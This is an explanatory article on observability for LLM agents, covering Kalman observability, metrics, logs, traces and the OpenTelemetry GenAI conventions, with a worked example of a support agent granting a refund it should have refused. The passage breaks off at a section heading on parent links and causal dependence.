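# Observability for LLM agents: what metrics, logs and traces can and cannot explain about a model's decisions

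## Metrics, logs, traces and the agents they are used on

Observability is the degree to which someone outside a running system can work out what is happening inside it from the data it emits. Software teams call this data telemetry and collect it in three main forms: metrics (numbers summarised over time), logs (timestamped messages) and traces (records of one request's path through a system). They now use the same tools on agents, in which a large language model (LLM) chooses which actions to take, such as searching a database, sending an email or paying out money. Engineers can usually use telemetry to find out why an ordinary program failed. An agent's telemetry is a good record of which actions it took, when, and at what cost, but often a poor guide to why it took one action rather than another.

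### From control theory to software

The term comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and industrial processes. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, asked when someone who can measure only some quantities of a system can recover the rest. He defined a system's state as the smallest set of numbers that one must know at a given moment to predict its later behaviour, and its outputs as the quantities one can measure directly. In the simplest version, time advances in steps, the state x is a list of n numbers, and two equations describe everything:

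x(k+1) = Φ x(k)  and  y(k) = b · x(k)

The matrix Φ maps the state at one step to the state at the next, and the weights b set how the instrument's reading y depends on the state. The system is completely observable if a finite sequence of readings determines the entire state exactly.

The state of a car moving at constant speed is two numbers, its position and its speed. An observer who reads the position twice can calculate the speed from the distance and time between the readings. An observer who reads only the speedometer gets the same number every time and never learns where the car is. Kalman proved a test that separates the two cases. The system is completely observable exactly when the n vectors bΦ⁻¹, bΦ⁻², … bΦ⁻ⁿ are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. His proof also shows that once one more reading adds nothing new, no later reading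 will, so recording for longer cannot make up for measuring the wrong quantity. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) later showed that the relations between a linear system's inputs and outputs determine only the part of the system that is both observable and controllable, so two systems that differ only in the rest produce the same record.

Software engineers borrowed the word and use it more loosely. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises telemetry, defines observability as understanding a system from the outside by asking questions about it, such as "Why is this happening?", without knowing its inner workings. By the primer's standard, a team has instrumented an application properly when its developers can troubleshoot a problem without first adding more measuring code. Engineers find out whether they recorded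 enough when something breaks; nobody writes down the equations of a web shop and proves that its logs determine its state, as Kalman's test would require.

Kalman's observer also has the advantage of knowing the system's dynamics, Φ. The fastest observation scheme in Kalman's paper runs an exact copy of those dynamics beside the real system and corrects the copy with each reading. The closest equivalent to Φ in software is the source code, and much of the success of metrics, logs and traces depends on the engineer having it.

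### Metrics and logs

A metric is a measurement that a program takes while it runs. OpenTelemetry's *Metrics* documentation describes several kinds. A counter only goes up and is used for totals, such as requests served or refunds issued. A gauge records a current value, such as memory in use. A histogram sorts values into ranges, so a team can see how many requests took less than a second. The program combines many measurements into a few statistics for each time period, which keeps resource use low enough to monitor metrics continuously and set alarms on them. These statistics omit the details of individual cases, so a histogram can show that one request was very slow but not which one.

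Engineers recover some of the detail by attaching labels to a metric, such as the name of a tool, and then filtering or grouping by them. The metrics server keeps a separate series of numbers for every combination of label values that occurs, and the number of series is called the metric's cardinality. Five agents, twenty tools and three possible outcomes make at most 300 series. Adding a session label on a day with 10,000 sessions raises the maximum to three million, and most of those series would hold only a handful of readings. In August 2026 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts OpenTelemetry, published advice from engineers who run agents in production. They use agent and tool names as labels, because there are few of them, but never session identifiers, because thousands of sessions a day would crash the server. Anything specific to one session has to go into logs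 or traces. Their rule of thumb is to use metrics for alerting and traces for debugging.

Logs are the oldest of the three forms. A developer adds a line of code that writes a timestamped message to a file. OpenTelemetry's *Logs* page recommends structured logs, in which every message has the same named fields with fixed types, because software can search millions of them reliably. Free text is easier for a person to read but much harder to analyse in bulk. A log contains whatever the developer chose to record, which sometimes includes the exact value that explains a failure. But on a busy server, the messages of hundreds of requests interleave, and a line such as "payment approved" may not show which request produced it.

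### Traces

Tracing puts that context back. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google built for tracing, and its basic design survives in today's tools. A single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each maintained by a different team. An engineer who noticed that searches had become slow might not be able to guess which service was at fault, and according to the paper, even the most experienced engineers "routinely guess wrong".

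Dapper records a span for each operation, typically one program's call to another. The span has a name, start and end times, and any notes the developer added. It also has its own ID and the ID of its parent, the operation that triggered it. All spans from the same request share a trace ID. Software can later use these IDs to collect a request's spans and rebuild the tree of operations, starting from the root span, which has no parent.

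The identifiers have to travel with the request. When service A calls service B, A's tracing library puts the trace ID and A's span ID into the message. B's library reads them, opens a new span with the same trace ID, and enters A's span as the parent. Web services pass the identifiers in a header named `traceparent`, for which OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* page gives this sample value:

`00-a0892f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-f03067aa0ba902b7-01`

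The W3C `traceparent` header contains a version number, the trace ID, the parent's span ID and a field of flags. OpenTelemetry calls the resulting information causal, which is true in the narrow sense that an engineer can see which operation called which. The parent IDs don't show whether the content of one result influenced a later step.

Tracing every request added too much overhead to Google's busiest services. On a web search cluster, Sigelman and colleagues found that average latency rose 16.3 percent when Dapper, Google's tracing system, traced every request, and about 2 percent, within the margin of error, when it traced one in sixteen. The first production version kept one trace in 1,024. They argued that this low rate was enough for high-volume services because any notable pattern that appears once will appear thousands of times. Sampling at that rate could miss important events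 in services with little traffic, so Google was moving to rates that adapt to the volume.

Engineers can sample traces in two ways, and OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* page describes the trade-offs. Head sampling decides whether to keep a trace at the start of a request, usually from the trace ID and a fixed percentage. It is simple and efficient, but it cannot favour traces that later turn out to contain an error. Tail sampling waits until most or all of a trace's spans have arrived, then applies rules, such as keeping every trace that contains an error, is slow, or has a particular attribute value. It requires machines that can hold a lot of unfinished data, hundreds of them in some systems, and someone who knows in advance what a bad trace looks like.

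Sigelman and colleagues at Google reported two further limits of Dapper that matter for agents. Dapper stored the names of the calls between programs but not their contents, because the contents could include private data that the engineers debugging the system had no right to see. Dapper was also effective at finding which part of a system was slow, but it was not always enough to find the cause. For example, a request might be slow only because other requests were ahead of it in a queue. Sigelman and colleagues suggest having the program write the queue's length into the span. This is a good remedy because the missing fact is a number that the program already holds and that an engineer can name.

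### From the program to the person reading

Dapper belonged to Google, and developers elsewhere had no standard way to instrument their code or send out the data. Two projects that tried to supply one, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, merged to form OpenTelemetry. It provides an API, a set of functions that programmers call to open a span or increase a counter, and libraries that implement those functions in many programming languages. It also defines shared names for common kinds of data, including the GenAI conventions for model calls and agents. Other products, called backends, store and display the data.

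A separate piece of software, the Collector, often sits between the program and the backend. According to OpenTelemetry's *Architecture* page, the Collector's receivers take data in, processors work on it, and exporters send it on. A processor can add or delete attributes, or drop data. OpenTelemetry's *Collector* page lists filtering sensitive data as one reason to run a Collector.

Programs send this telemetry using OTLP, the OpenTelemetry Protocol. OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.11.0* defines how programs encode telemetry and deliver it over gRPC and HTTP, two common methods for exchanging messages. The receiver acknowledges what it gets, but only for a single hop; the specification does not cover delivery across a chain of Collectors. If the receiver reports that it cannot decode a batch, the sender must discard it. A trace therefore contains only the data that remains after sampling,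 filtering and transport, so a missing span is weak evidence that the operation never took place.

### One web request

Suppose a web shop handles refunds with an online form and ordinary code. The rule allows refunds within 30 days of the order. A customer submits the form for an order that is 45 days old and receives the refund anyway.

The form opens a root span named `POST /refunds`. Beneath it sit three more spans, for the order lookup, the policy check and the payment, and all of them finished without error. An engineer opens the policy check and finds two attributes that a developer had the foresight to record: an order age of 45 and a limit of 60. The span's name leads to a function in the source code, and the function contains a line like this:

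`if order_age_days <= refund_limit_days: approve()`

The program approved the refund because 45 is less than the limit of 60. The engineer can tell, without running anything, that the program would have refused if the limit had been 30. The engineer can then trace the 60 to a settings file that somebody forgot to update. If the developer had not recorded the two values, the engineer could run the function again on the same order and get the same answer.

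Many faults in conventional software are harder to diagnose than this one. Some depend on timing and never recur, and a trace may lack the fact needed to explain the fault, as with Dapper's queues. But an engineer can still read the branch's condition, which lists everything the branch depends on.

### How an agent runs

Now let an agent do the job. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability*, a blog post from 2025, describes agents as systems in which LLMs "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Mechanically, an agent is a loop that an ordinary program runs around a model:

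1. The program assembles the context, which is all the text the model will process on this call: the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and any documents that a search has returned. Software cuts this text into tokens, pieces that are often about as long as a short word.
2. The model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next.
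3. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the model compute again. This is token sampling, and it has nothing to do with trace sampling. It repeats until the output is complete. Many models write intermediate reasoning text before they get to an answer or an action.
4. If the output has the form of a tool call, with the name of a tool and its arguments, the program runs that tool. The model itself only produces text.
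5. The program appends the tool's result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final reply instead of another tool call.

The probabilities in step 2 come from scores. If the model gives token i the score zᵢ, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where τ, the temperature, is a setting that the developer chooses. Suppose that at the point where the agent names its next tool only two continuations have any real chance, `issue_refund` and `decline_refund`, that each is a single token, and that the first scores 0.85 higher. At a temperature of 1 the agent issues the refund about 70 percent of the time. Halve the temperature and the figure rises to about 85 percent. Two customers with exactly the same context can get different answers, and part of the explanation for either answer is the luck of the draw. Always taking the highest-scoring token removes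 that source of chance, though repeated runs on production hardware can still differ.

A decision here is a point where the model's output selects among the agent's possible actions: which tool to call, with which arguments, or whether to stop and reply. Most tokens do not select an action. A decision can also come earlier than it appears to. If the reasoning text already states that the order qualifies for a refund, the `issue_refund` call a hundred tokens later may be nearly determined.

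The agent has no equivalent of the web shop's `if` line. An engineer can read the loop's code, but it only runs whichever tool the model names. That choice comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights file can print them all, so the equations are available, as they are to Kalman's observer, but nobody can look up the refund rule in the weights.

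In a post for CNCF, engineers report that their agents fail by looping, using up tokens and producing plausible output that is subtly wrong, rather than by crashing with an error message that points to a line of code. The team's traces record each model call, tool call and handover to another agent, with its time and cost. The post describes this as "the full decision history", which is generous, because a list of calls shows the actions the agent took but not the alternatives or the reasons for the choice.

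### A refund that should have been refused

In this invented example, a retailer's support agent can look up orders, search the company's policy documents, and issue or decline refunds. A customer asks for a refund on an order she placed 45 days earlier. She writes that she has lost her job and begs for an exception. The agent's policy search returns the current policy, which allows refunds within 30 days, and an outdated version, which allows them within 60. The agent grants the refund.

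The trace has a root span for the whole run and seven spans beneath it:

| Span | Result |
|---|---|
| Model call 1 | Tool call: look up the order |
| Order lookup | Order found, dated 09/10 |
| Model call 2 | Tool call: search the refund policy |
| Policy search | Two documents found |
| Model call 3 | Tool call: issue the refund |
| Refund payment | Money paid out |
| Model call 4 | Friendly confirmation to the customer |

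A span's status can be Error, Ok or Unset, according to OpenTelemetry's *Traces* page. Unset is the default and means that the operation completed without an error. The order lookup found the order, the search found policies, and the payment service made the payment. Each operation completed its own task, so none of their spans has the status Error.

The retailer may not have the trace. A tail-sampling rule that keeps errors and slow runs would drop this run, and head sampling at 1 percent would keep it one time in a hundred. The run also shows none of the warning signs on the CNCF list, such as unusual cost or the same tool call several times in a row. The retailer could write a rule that keeps every run that includes a refund. It might not need to sample at all, since OpenTelemetry suggests that systems with only tens of small traces per second can keep everything. Suppose the trace was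 kept and someone in accounts has spotted the payment.

There are three possible explanations for the agent's decision. It may have followed the outdated policy, which allows a refund after 45 days. It may have had the right policy and date in its context but yielded to the customer's pleading. Or it may have misread the date, because the order system writes 10 September in the American format, as 09/10, which means 9 October in most of Europe. An order placed on 9 October would be only 16 days old and qualify under either policy. More than one explanation may also apply. For example, the pleading may have had an effect only because the outdated policy made a refund look defensible.

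Each explanation needs a different fix. If the old policy was to blame, someone should delete it. If it was the pleading, the developers might rewrite the instructions or require a human to approve exceptions. If it was the date, they should change the format or have ordinary code calculate the order's age. A team that picks the wrong fix will go on paying wrong refunds. The retailer could block these refunds, whatever the cause, by building a 30-day check into the payment tool, and for a rule this simple it probably should. But much of an agent's appeal is that it can handle requests for which nobody has written such a check.

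"Why did the agent do that?" can stand for any of four questions, and they need different evidence:

| Question | In the refund run | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Which calls the agent made, in what order, and what came back | A complete trace |
| Where did the error begin? | At the order lookup, at the policy search or at the third model call | A judgement of each step against what it should have produced |
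| What did the decision depend on? | Whether the refund would have gone out without the old policy, without the pleading, or with an unambiguous date | Further runs, each with one of these things changed |
| What computation produced it? | How the network turned the context into a high score for `issue_refund` | Measurements of the numbers inside the network while it ran |

The answers are related but not interchangeable. To locate the error, an investigator has to know what the decision depended on. If the search returned an outdated document but the model ignored it and misread the date, the wrong refund did not begin with the search. Knowing what the decision depended on still does not establish how the model computed it. An engineer might find that the model grants the refund only when the old policy is present, and still not know whether it compared 45 with 60 or merely responded to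 a second document about refunds. In the web shop, one line of code performed the computation, showed what the approval depended on, and pointed to the settings file where the error began.

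## What the OpenTelemetry specifications record about an agent

Engineers have to answer all four questions from fields that software recorded. For agents, OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions increasingly determine what those fields are. These documents list and define fields such as `gen_ai.tool.name` and specify which ones a program should record by default. They are good evidence of what a compliant trace can contain but weaker evidence of what companies keep, because a team can switch on optional fields, leave out recommended ones or add its own.

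OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives every field one of four requirement levels. Programs must always include Required fields, and must include Conditionally Required fields when a stated condition holds, such as `error.type` when the operation fails. They normally include Recommended fields, and include Opt-In fields only if the user asks for them. In the span for a model call, only the kind of operation and the provider are Required. The model's name, the temperature and the token counts are Conditionally Required or Recommended, and everything the model read or wrote is Opt-In.

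### Spans, metrics and evaluations

An agent run normally starts with an `invoke_agent` span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* distinguishes agents that run inside the caller's program from agents that run as a remote service. In the remote case, the caller's telemetry records one long request unless the service sends its own telemetry. A separate `create_agent` span is mainly for remote services, where a developer sets up an agent before using it.

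In January 2026 OpenTelemetry contributors proposed an `invoke_workflow` span for agents and steps that run "through predefined code paths", and the conventions now include it. For example, a retailer has a workflow if it always passes a complaint to a sorting agent and then to a refund agent. An engineer can already find that order in the code, so the workflow span covers the part of the system that was easiest to explain.

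The agent's span has spans beneath it for model calls, tool calls and searches. A model call's span has a name such as `chat support-model`. A tool span, named `execute_tool` plus the tool's name, covers the time the tool runs. A `retrieval` span covers a search through documents and identifies the collection. The field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes nine standard operation names, all for things a program does, such as calling a model or running a tool. None stands for a decision, so a reader who sees `execute_tool issue_refund` has to infer that the model call before it chose the refund.

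The conventions also define two histograms for model calls, one for duration and one for tokens. *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* recommends token ranges that grow by a factor of four, from 1 up to about 67 million, so a call that used 5,000 tokens and one that used 15,000 fall in the same range. If a provider reports both the tokens used and the tokens billed, the conventions require the program to report the billed number. These metrics are meant for catching unexpectedly high bills or a slow provider, and the wrong refund would appear in them only as four ordinary calls.

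An evaluation is a judgement of one of the agent's responses, made afterwards by a person, a program or a second model. It is added to the telemetry as a timestamped event with fields for the name of the test, a numerical score, a label such as `pass` or `fail`, and a free-text `gen_ai.evaluation.explanation`. This is the only field in the conventions with "explanation" in its name, and it holds the evaluator's explanation of the score. An evaluator that checked the refund against the 30-day policy might record `fail` and note that the order was 45 days old. That would help an engineer find where the error began, but an evaluator that read the same outdated policy as the agent would record `pass`.

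Tools often run in a separate program, which many agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for messages between AI applications and the services that supply data and tools. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists a separate set of conventions for MCP. The client passes its trace and span IDs to the server, as web services do with `traceparent`, so the server's spans can join the same trace. If the retailer's order system sits behind an MCP server, an engineer can follow the order lookup into that server and find out where the date 09/10 came from, but the server's spans don't show how the model interpreted the date.

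### The refund run in OpenTelemetry's terms

With default settings, a program might record the refund run like this. The structure and field names follow the conventions, but the values are invented. The tree omits times, statuses and most repeated fields.

```
invoke_agent refund-support
│     gen_ai.agent.version: 2.3.0
│     gen_ai.conversation.id: conv_8841
├── chat support-model
│     gen_ai.usage.input_tokens: 1240
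│     gen_ai.usage.output_tokens: 46
│     gen_ai.response.finish_reasons: ["tool_call"]
├── execute_tool look_up_order
│     gen_ai.tool.call.id: call_1
├── chat support-model
│     gen_ai.usage.input_tokens: 1360
│     gen_ai.usage.output_tokens: 52
│     gen_ai.response.finish_reasons: ["tool_call"]
├── retrieval refund-policies
│     gen_ai.data_source.id: refund-policies
├── chat support-model
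│     gen_ai.request.temperature: 1.0
│     gen_ai.usage.input_tokens: 2890
│     gen_ai.usage.output_tokens: 212
│     gen_ai.usage.reasoning.output_tokens: 180
│     gen_ai.response.finish_reasons: ["tool_call"]
├── execute_tool issue_refund
│     gen_ai.tool.call.id: call_3
└── chat support-model
      gen_ai.usage.input_tokens: 2960
      gen_ai.usage.output_tokens: 88
      gen_ai.response.finish_reasons: ["stop"]
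```

An engineer can see from this trace that the agent looked up an order, searched the policies and then paid a refund. The input grew by 1,530 tokens between the second and third model calls, and most of that must be search results. But the trace doesn't contain the customer's message or the amount of the refund. The order date and the number of policies found, which appeared in the simpler table of this run, are also missing because they come from Opt-In fields.

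The fields bear on the four questions as follows:

| Fields | Recorded by default? | Question they help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Span names, order and parent IDs; `gen_ai.tool.name` | Yes | What happened? |
| `gen_ai.usage.*`; `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Yes | What happened? They give the cost of each call and how its output ended |
| `gen_ai.request.model`, `.temperature`, `.seed` | Yes, where they apply | What did the decision depend on? Only as settings for a further run |
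| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No | What happened, and where did the error begin? |
| `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | No | Where did the error begin? It would list the outdated policy |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | No | What did the decision depend on? They contain the possible influences |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | No | What happened? It can include reasoning text |
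| `gen_ai.evaluation.*` | Only if someone runs an evaluation | Where did the error begin? |
| None | | What computation produced it? |

The last row is empty because the conventions have no field for activations, the numbers computed inside the network. They also have no field for the probabilities the model gave to the actions it didn't take. The trace records the temperature, but without the model's scores nobody can calculate whether the probability of this refund was 70 percent or 99 percent.

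OpenTelemetry defines `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` as the reasons the model stopped generating tokens. The value `stop` means the model finished its output, `length` means it reached the token limit, and `tool_call` means it ended by requesting a tool (the exact labels vary between providers). The field doesn't explain the agent's decision, since it would contain the same `tool_call` if the agent had called `decline_refund`.

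The reasoning field, `gen_ai.usage.reasoning.output_tokens`, is a recent addition that records only the number of reasoning tokens. OpenTelemetry includes these tokens in the output total, so in the refund run 180 of the 212 output tokens were reasoning and the other 32 were the tool call. The model evidently wrote a longish paragraph before it issued the refund, but the engineer can't tell whether it was about the 60-day limit, the customer's lost job or an order placed in October. Turning on content capture may not help, because some providers bill for reasoning without returning the full text.

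### Three ways to handle the text

*Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an older version of OpenTelemetry's rules, allowed instrumentation (the code that takes the measurements) to capture prompts and outputs as long as users could turn the capture off. The first reason given for requiring this option was privacy, since people may type sensitive information into these applications. Under the later, stricter rule, instrumentation should leave out instructions, inputs and outputs by default and let users opt in.

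Developers now have three options. They can keep the default and record no text. They can put the text on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to cases such as testing, where the volume is manageable and either no privacy rules apply or the storage complies with them. Or they can store the text elsewhere and put only a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for production systems that handle large volumes or sensitive data.

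Part of the reason is size. An agent typically resends the whole conversation with every model call, so the four inputs of the refund run add up to 8,450 tokens, although the last one repeats nearly everything in the other three. Separate storage also lets the company set separate permissions. An engineer who needs to know that the payment service was slow usually has no reason to read a customer's account of losing her job.

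Dapper, Google's tracing system, did not record the contents of messages, for much the same reason. This probably did less harm, because Google's engineers could still read the code that handled the messages. An agent's prompt partly determines what the agent does, as code does in an ordinary program, so leaving it out removes more of the explanation.

A developer can supply a function that receives the text of each model call together with its span and uploads the text to external storage. Under the OpenTelemetry specification, instrumentation should call this function whether or not trace sampling keeps the span, so the retailer could have the text of the refund run even if it kept only one trace in a hundred. In April 2026, the specification still had a to-do note in place of a common format for references to stored text, so one company's viewer may not be able to find text that another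 company's software stored.

Some of the text can be missing even when capture is switched on. Instrumentation may shorten or filter messages, and a long prompt can exceed the size limits of the backend that stores it. The upload function can also edit the text before it is recorded, and a company would normally remove personal details at that step. In the refund run, a filter that deleted the customer's personal circumstances would also delete the evidence that her pleading might have swayed the agent.

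### What content capture adds

The standard can record much more than it does by default. With content capture on, `gen_ai.input.messages` contains the customer's plea, the date 09/10 and the text of both policies, in the order the program sent them to the model. `gen_ai.tool.definitions` shows that `decline_refund` was available. `gen_ai.output.messages` contains the exact tool call and, where the provider returns it, the reasoning text. An engineer who opened this trace might notice the outdated policy within minutes and delete it, which would be worth doing whether or not the policy had affected the model's decision.

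Some monitoring products already depend on the text of an agent's input and output. Splunk's documentation for agent observability lists both as Required on agent spans. Splunk accepts them under OpenTelemetry's names or as `input.value` and `output.value`, the names in OpenInference, a related set of conventions from the observability company Arize. A team that follows OpenTelemetry's defaults would send spans to Splunk without the input or output.

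The text also makes experiments possible. With the messages, tool definitions, model name and settings from the third model call, an engineer could send the call again without the outdated policy and see what the agent does. (How much investigators lose when the text is missing is something researchers have measured, and a later section covers it.)

From the trace alone, a reader can tell that the old policy, the pleading and the ambiguous date were all in the context and that each could have influenced the decision, but not whether any of them did.

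OpenTelemetry's retrieval field asks for at least an ID and a relevance score for each document. The score is the search system's estimate of how well the document matched the query, made before the model read it, so it doesn't measure how much the document influenced the model. If the current policy scored 0.94 and the outdated one 0.91, the model could still have relied entirely on the outdated one. A program can also comply without recording the document's text, so a trace may point to a document that somebody has since edited.

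### An unfinished standard, already in use

OpenTelemetry formed a working group for generative AI in April 2024, initially to cover calls to models, according to Greptime (2026), a database vendor. The field names have changed several times since. `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` became `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, and `gen_ai.system` became `gen_ai.provider.name`. Two early fields for text, `gen_ai.prompt` and `gen_ai.completion`, have been removed.

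OpenTelemetry told the maintainers of existing instrumentation to keep sending the old names by default so that dashboards wouldn't break. Users have to request the newest version with a setting. Two agents built a year apart in the same company can therefore report the same quantity under different names, and an engineer who searches for only one name will miss the other agent's runs.

In June 2026 the project moved the conventions into a separate repository, `semantic-conventions-genai`, so that they could develop independently of the rest of OpenTelemetry. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that as of 21 August the repository had no official release and still marked the conventions as "Development", the project's label for work that may still change. According to OpenTelemetry's description, the repository covers spans, metrics and events for model clients, MCP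 and individual providers. OpenTelemetry has replaced the old overview with a *Moved* notice that directs readers to the new location.

Companies have adopted the conventions without waiting for a release. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began to offer traces in this format as a public beta. According to its announcement, *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026), customers use the Claude Console to choose a monitoring tool, which then receives traces of what their agents do, including each call to a model or a tool, with latency, token counts and IDs. Anthropic's programming libraries export traces automatically.

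The announcement lists more than ten compatible products, and *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* (Daws, 2026) reported the addition of another in November. The export fills a gap for agents that Anthropic hosts, because the customer's own instrumentation can't follow the individual steps on Anthropic's servers.

Anthropic also advises customers on how far to trust an agent: "Review its traces, then widen its access as it proves reliable." This is sensible if the reviewers check outcomes. But a reviewer who looked only at latency, token counts and IDs would find nothing wrong with the refund run and would count it in the agent's favour.

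Frameworks for building agents differ in their internals, so somebody has to write and maintain instrumentation for each one. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation* (2026) describes a trial in which a team of AI agents did much of this work. The agents inspected a framework, proposed a plan and wrote the code. Engineers reviewed the plan and the result, and a tool called Weaver checked the resulting telemetry. If this works well, compliant traces should become much more common, though they can still leave out all of the text.

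### How much of a decision can a reader reconstruct?

In May 2026 an independent researcher tried to measure how much of a decision survives in different trace formats. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, used a checklist of seven items:

- the inputs to the decision
- the policy behind it
- the identity of the operator
- what the agent had permission to do
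- the model's reasoning
- the action
- the state of things afterwards

A program read one example trace in each format and marked every item as fully recoverable, partly recoverable, missing or opaque. "Opaque" means the evidence exists in principle but outsiders can't inspect it. Fully recoverable items scored 1, partly recoverable items scored 0.5, and missing and opaque items scored 0.

| Format | Completeness | Items not fully recoverable |
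|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | 85.7% | Reasoning |
| OpenAI Agents | 85.7% | Reasoning |
| LangSmith | 71.4% | Reasoning, state afterwards |
| Anthropic tool use | 71.4% | Reasoning, policy |
| OpenTelemetry GenAI (Google Vertex) | 42.9% | Reasoning, policy, permission, state afterwards |
| Model Context Protocol | 42.9% | Reasoning, policy, operator; inputs and state afterwards in part |

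The action was fully recoverable in all six formats, but the reasoning was not fully recoverable in any of them. Solozobov says OpenTelemetry scored low because its conventions don't require a program to record the policy, the permission or the resulting state. He uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that a trace contains enough to reconstruct the decision just because the trace exists.

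The percentages are only rough evidence. Solozobov designed the checklist, wrote the program and was the only annotator. He scored one trace per format, each a hand-made example that came with the program and contained placeholder values instead of real data. Each score covers only seven items, so a single missing entry lowers it by about 14 points. The Bedrock example got full marks for policy because it contained a step that named the active policy, "refund-policy-v3". Without that step, Bedrock would have scored 71.4 percent. A developer could also add such an entry to an OpenTelemetry trace and raise its score. Solozobov acknowledges these limits and says the pilot does not rank the vendors.

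The result for reasoning also adds little independent evidence, though it is consistent with what the specifications allow. The paper's definition of "opaque" already names model reasoning as the item that falls into this category in every format surveyed. Whether a real trace contains reasoning text depends on the provider and on whether the team has switched on content capture, and one artificial example per format can't test that.

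On the policy item, three of the formats scored full marks and three scored nothing, depending on whether the example had an explicit entry for the policy. Teams could easily add one, and Solozobov is probably right that its absence makes an investigation harder. But such an entry only identifies the policy that the surrounding software treated as in force. The refund agent had two policies in its context, so its trace could contain an entry for the current 30-day policy and score full marks on this item even if the model followed the 60-day one.

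## Why identical telemetry can come from different decisions

Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly grants three refunds. Each time its context contains the outdated policy, a plea for an exception and an ambiguous date. In the first run the agent follows the outdated policy, in the second it yields to the plea, and in the third it misreads the date. With default settings, all three runs can leave the same trace, apart from IDs and times. An engineer can't tell from one of these traces why the agent granted the refund, even with better analysis software.

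### The formal argument

Let e be a full execution, meaning everything that happened in a run, including all the text and every number the network computed. Telemetry is a function g that turns e into a visible record g(e) and discards the rest. An analysis is another function, A, which takes the record and names a cause. If two executions leave the same record, then

g(e₁) = g(e₂), so A(g(e₁)) = A(g(e₂))

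When two runs produce identical telemetry, an analysis of that telemetry gives the same answer for both. If their causes differ, at least one answer is wrong. Guessing at random doesn't help, because if the two runs are equally common, no method can be right more than half the time.

Statisticians call such executions observationally equivalent. A cause is identifiable from the telemetry if executions with different causes never leave the same record. Identifiability depends on the question as well as the record. For example, the refund trace identifies which tool the agent called but not why. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) applies the idea to agents by constructing pairs of failed runs with different origins but identical records (a later section covers its experiments).

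Engineers worked out the same condition for machines long before LLM agents existed. Cassez (2010), in *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms*, credits the original framework to Sampath and colleagues. In this framework, an observer sees only some of a machine's events and never sees the fault itself. A diagnoser must raise an alarm within a fixed delay after a fault, without ever raising a false one. Such a diagnoser can exist only if every run that has continued for that delay after a fault looks different to the observer from every fault-free run.

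In Cassez's example, the observer sees two events and the time between them. In one version of the machine, a gap of more than 3 time units occurs only after a fault, so a clock is enough to detect the fault. In another version, a gap of 2.7 units can occur with or without a fault, and the two runs look the same however long the observer waits. Given a finite-state model of a machine, a program can check in advance whether a diagnoser is possible. Nobody has such a model of an LLM agent, so a team can't run this check on its telemetry.

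### Bayes' rule and the refund

The traces of real runs are rarely identical in every field, so it's useful to ask how much a given field should change an engineer's mind. Suppose that, from past cases, the retailer's engineers put the probability of the outdated policy at 50 percent, the pleading at 20 percent and the misread date at 30 percent. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that only one of them was at work. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation H after seeing a record r:

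P(H | r) = P(r | H) P(H) / Σⱼ P(r | Hⱼ) P(Hⱼ)

Here P(r | H) is the probability of getting this record if H is true. If it is the same under all three explanations, it cancels, and the posterior probabilities equal the prior ones. The default fields come close to this, so the trace gives the engineers little reason to change their view of which explanation is right. Under each explanation, the agent calls the same tools in the same order, and the model receives the same 2,890 input tokens before it issues the refund.

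Other metadata can discriminate, as these invented figures show:

| What the engineers learn | Outdated policy | Pleading | Misread date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only fields that are equally likely under each explanation | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| The model wrote 180 reasoning tokens, which is twice as likely if it was weighing a plea | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Document IDs show that the search did not return the outdated policy | 0% | 40% | 60% |
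| Document IDs show that it did, and it would have done so in only a quarter of cases under the other explanations | 80% | 8% | 12% |

The most useful addition is the document IDs, which come from `gen_ai.retrieval.documents`, one of OpenTelemetry's Opt-In fields. If the outdated policy isn't among them, the engineers can rule it out, because the agent can't have followed a document it never received. But receiving a policy doesn't prove that the agent followed it. If the search returns both policies every time, the IDs are equally likely under all three explanations and don't help the engineers tell which is correct.

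In the reasoning-token row, 180 tokens are twice as likely after a plea. To measure that ratio, the engineers need a set of earlier runs whose causes they already know.

Either result from the document IDs leaves the odds of the pleading to the misread date at two to three. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues more generally that people can still learn from data when the quantity they want isn't identifiable. But some uncertainty will usually remain, even with unlimited data, unless they add assumptions.

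Data from many runs can separate explanations that a single trace can't. If the outdated policy is the cause, there should be no wrong refunds for orders more than 60 days old. If the agent is misreading dates, it should make no mistakes on orders from the 13th of the month onwards, because 09/20 can't be read as a day followed by a month. An engineer could test both predictions by matching refunds with the order database, without reading any prompts. This would reveal the usual cause of wrong refunds, but any particular one could still have a different cause.

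### Parent links and causal dependence

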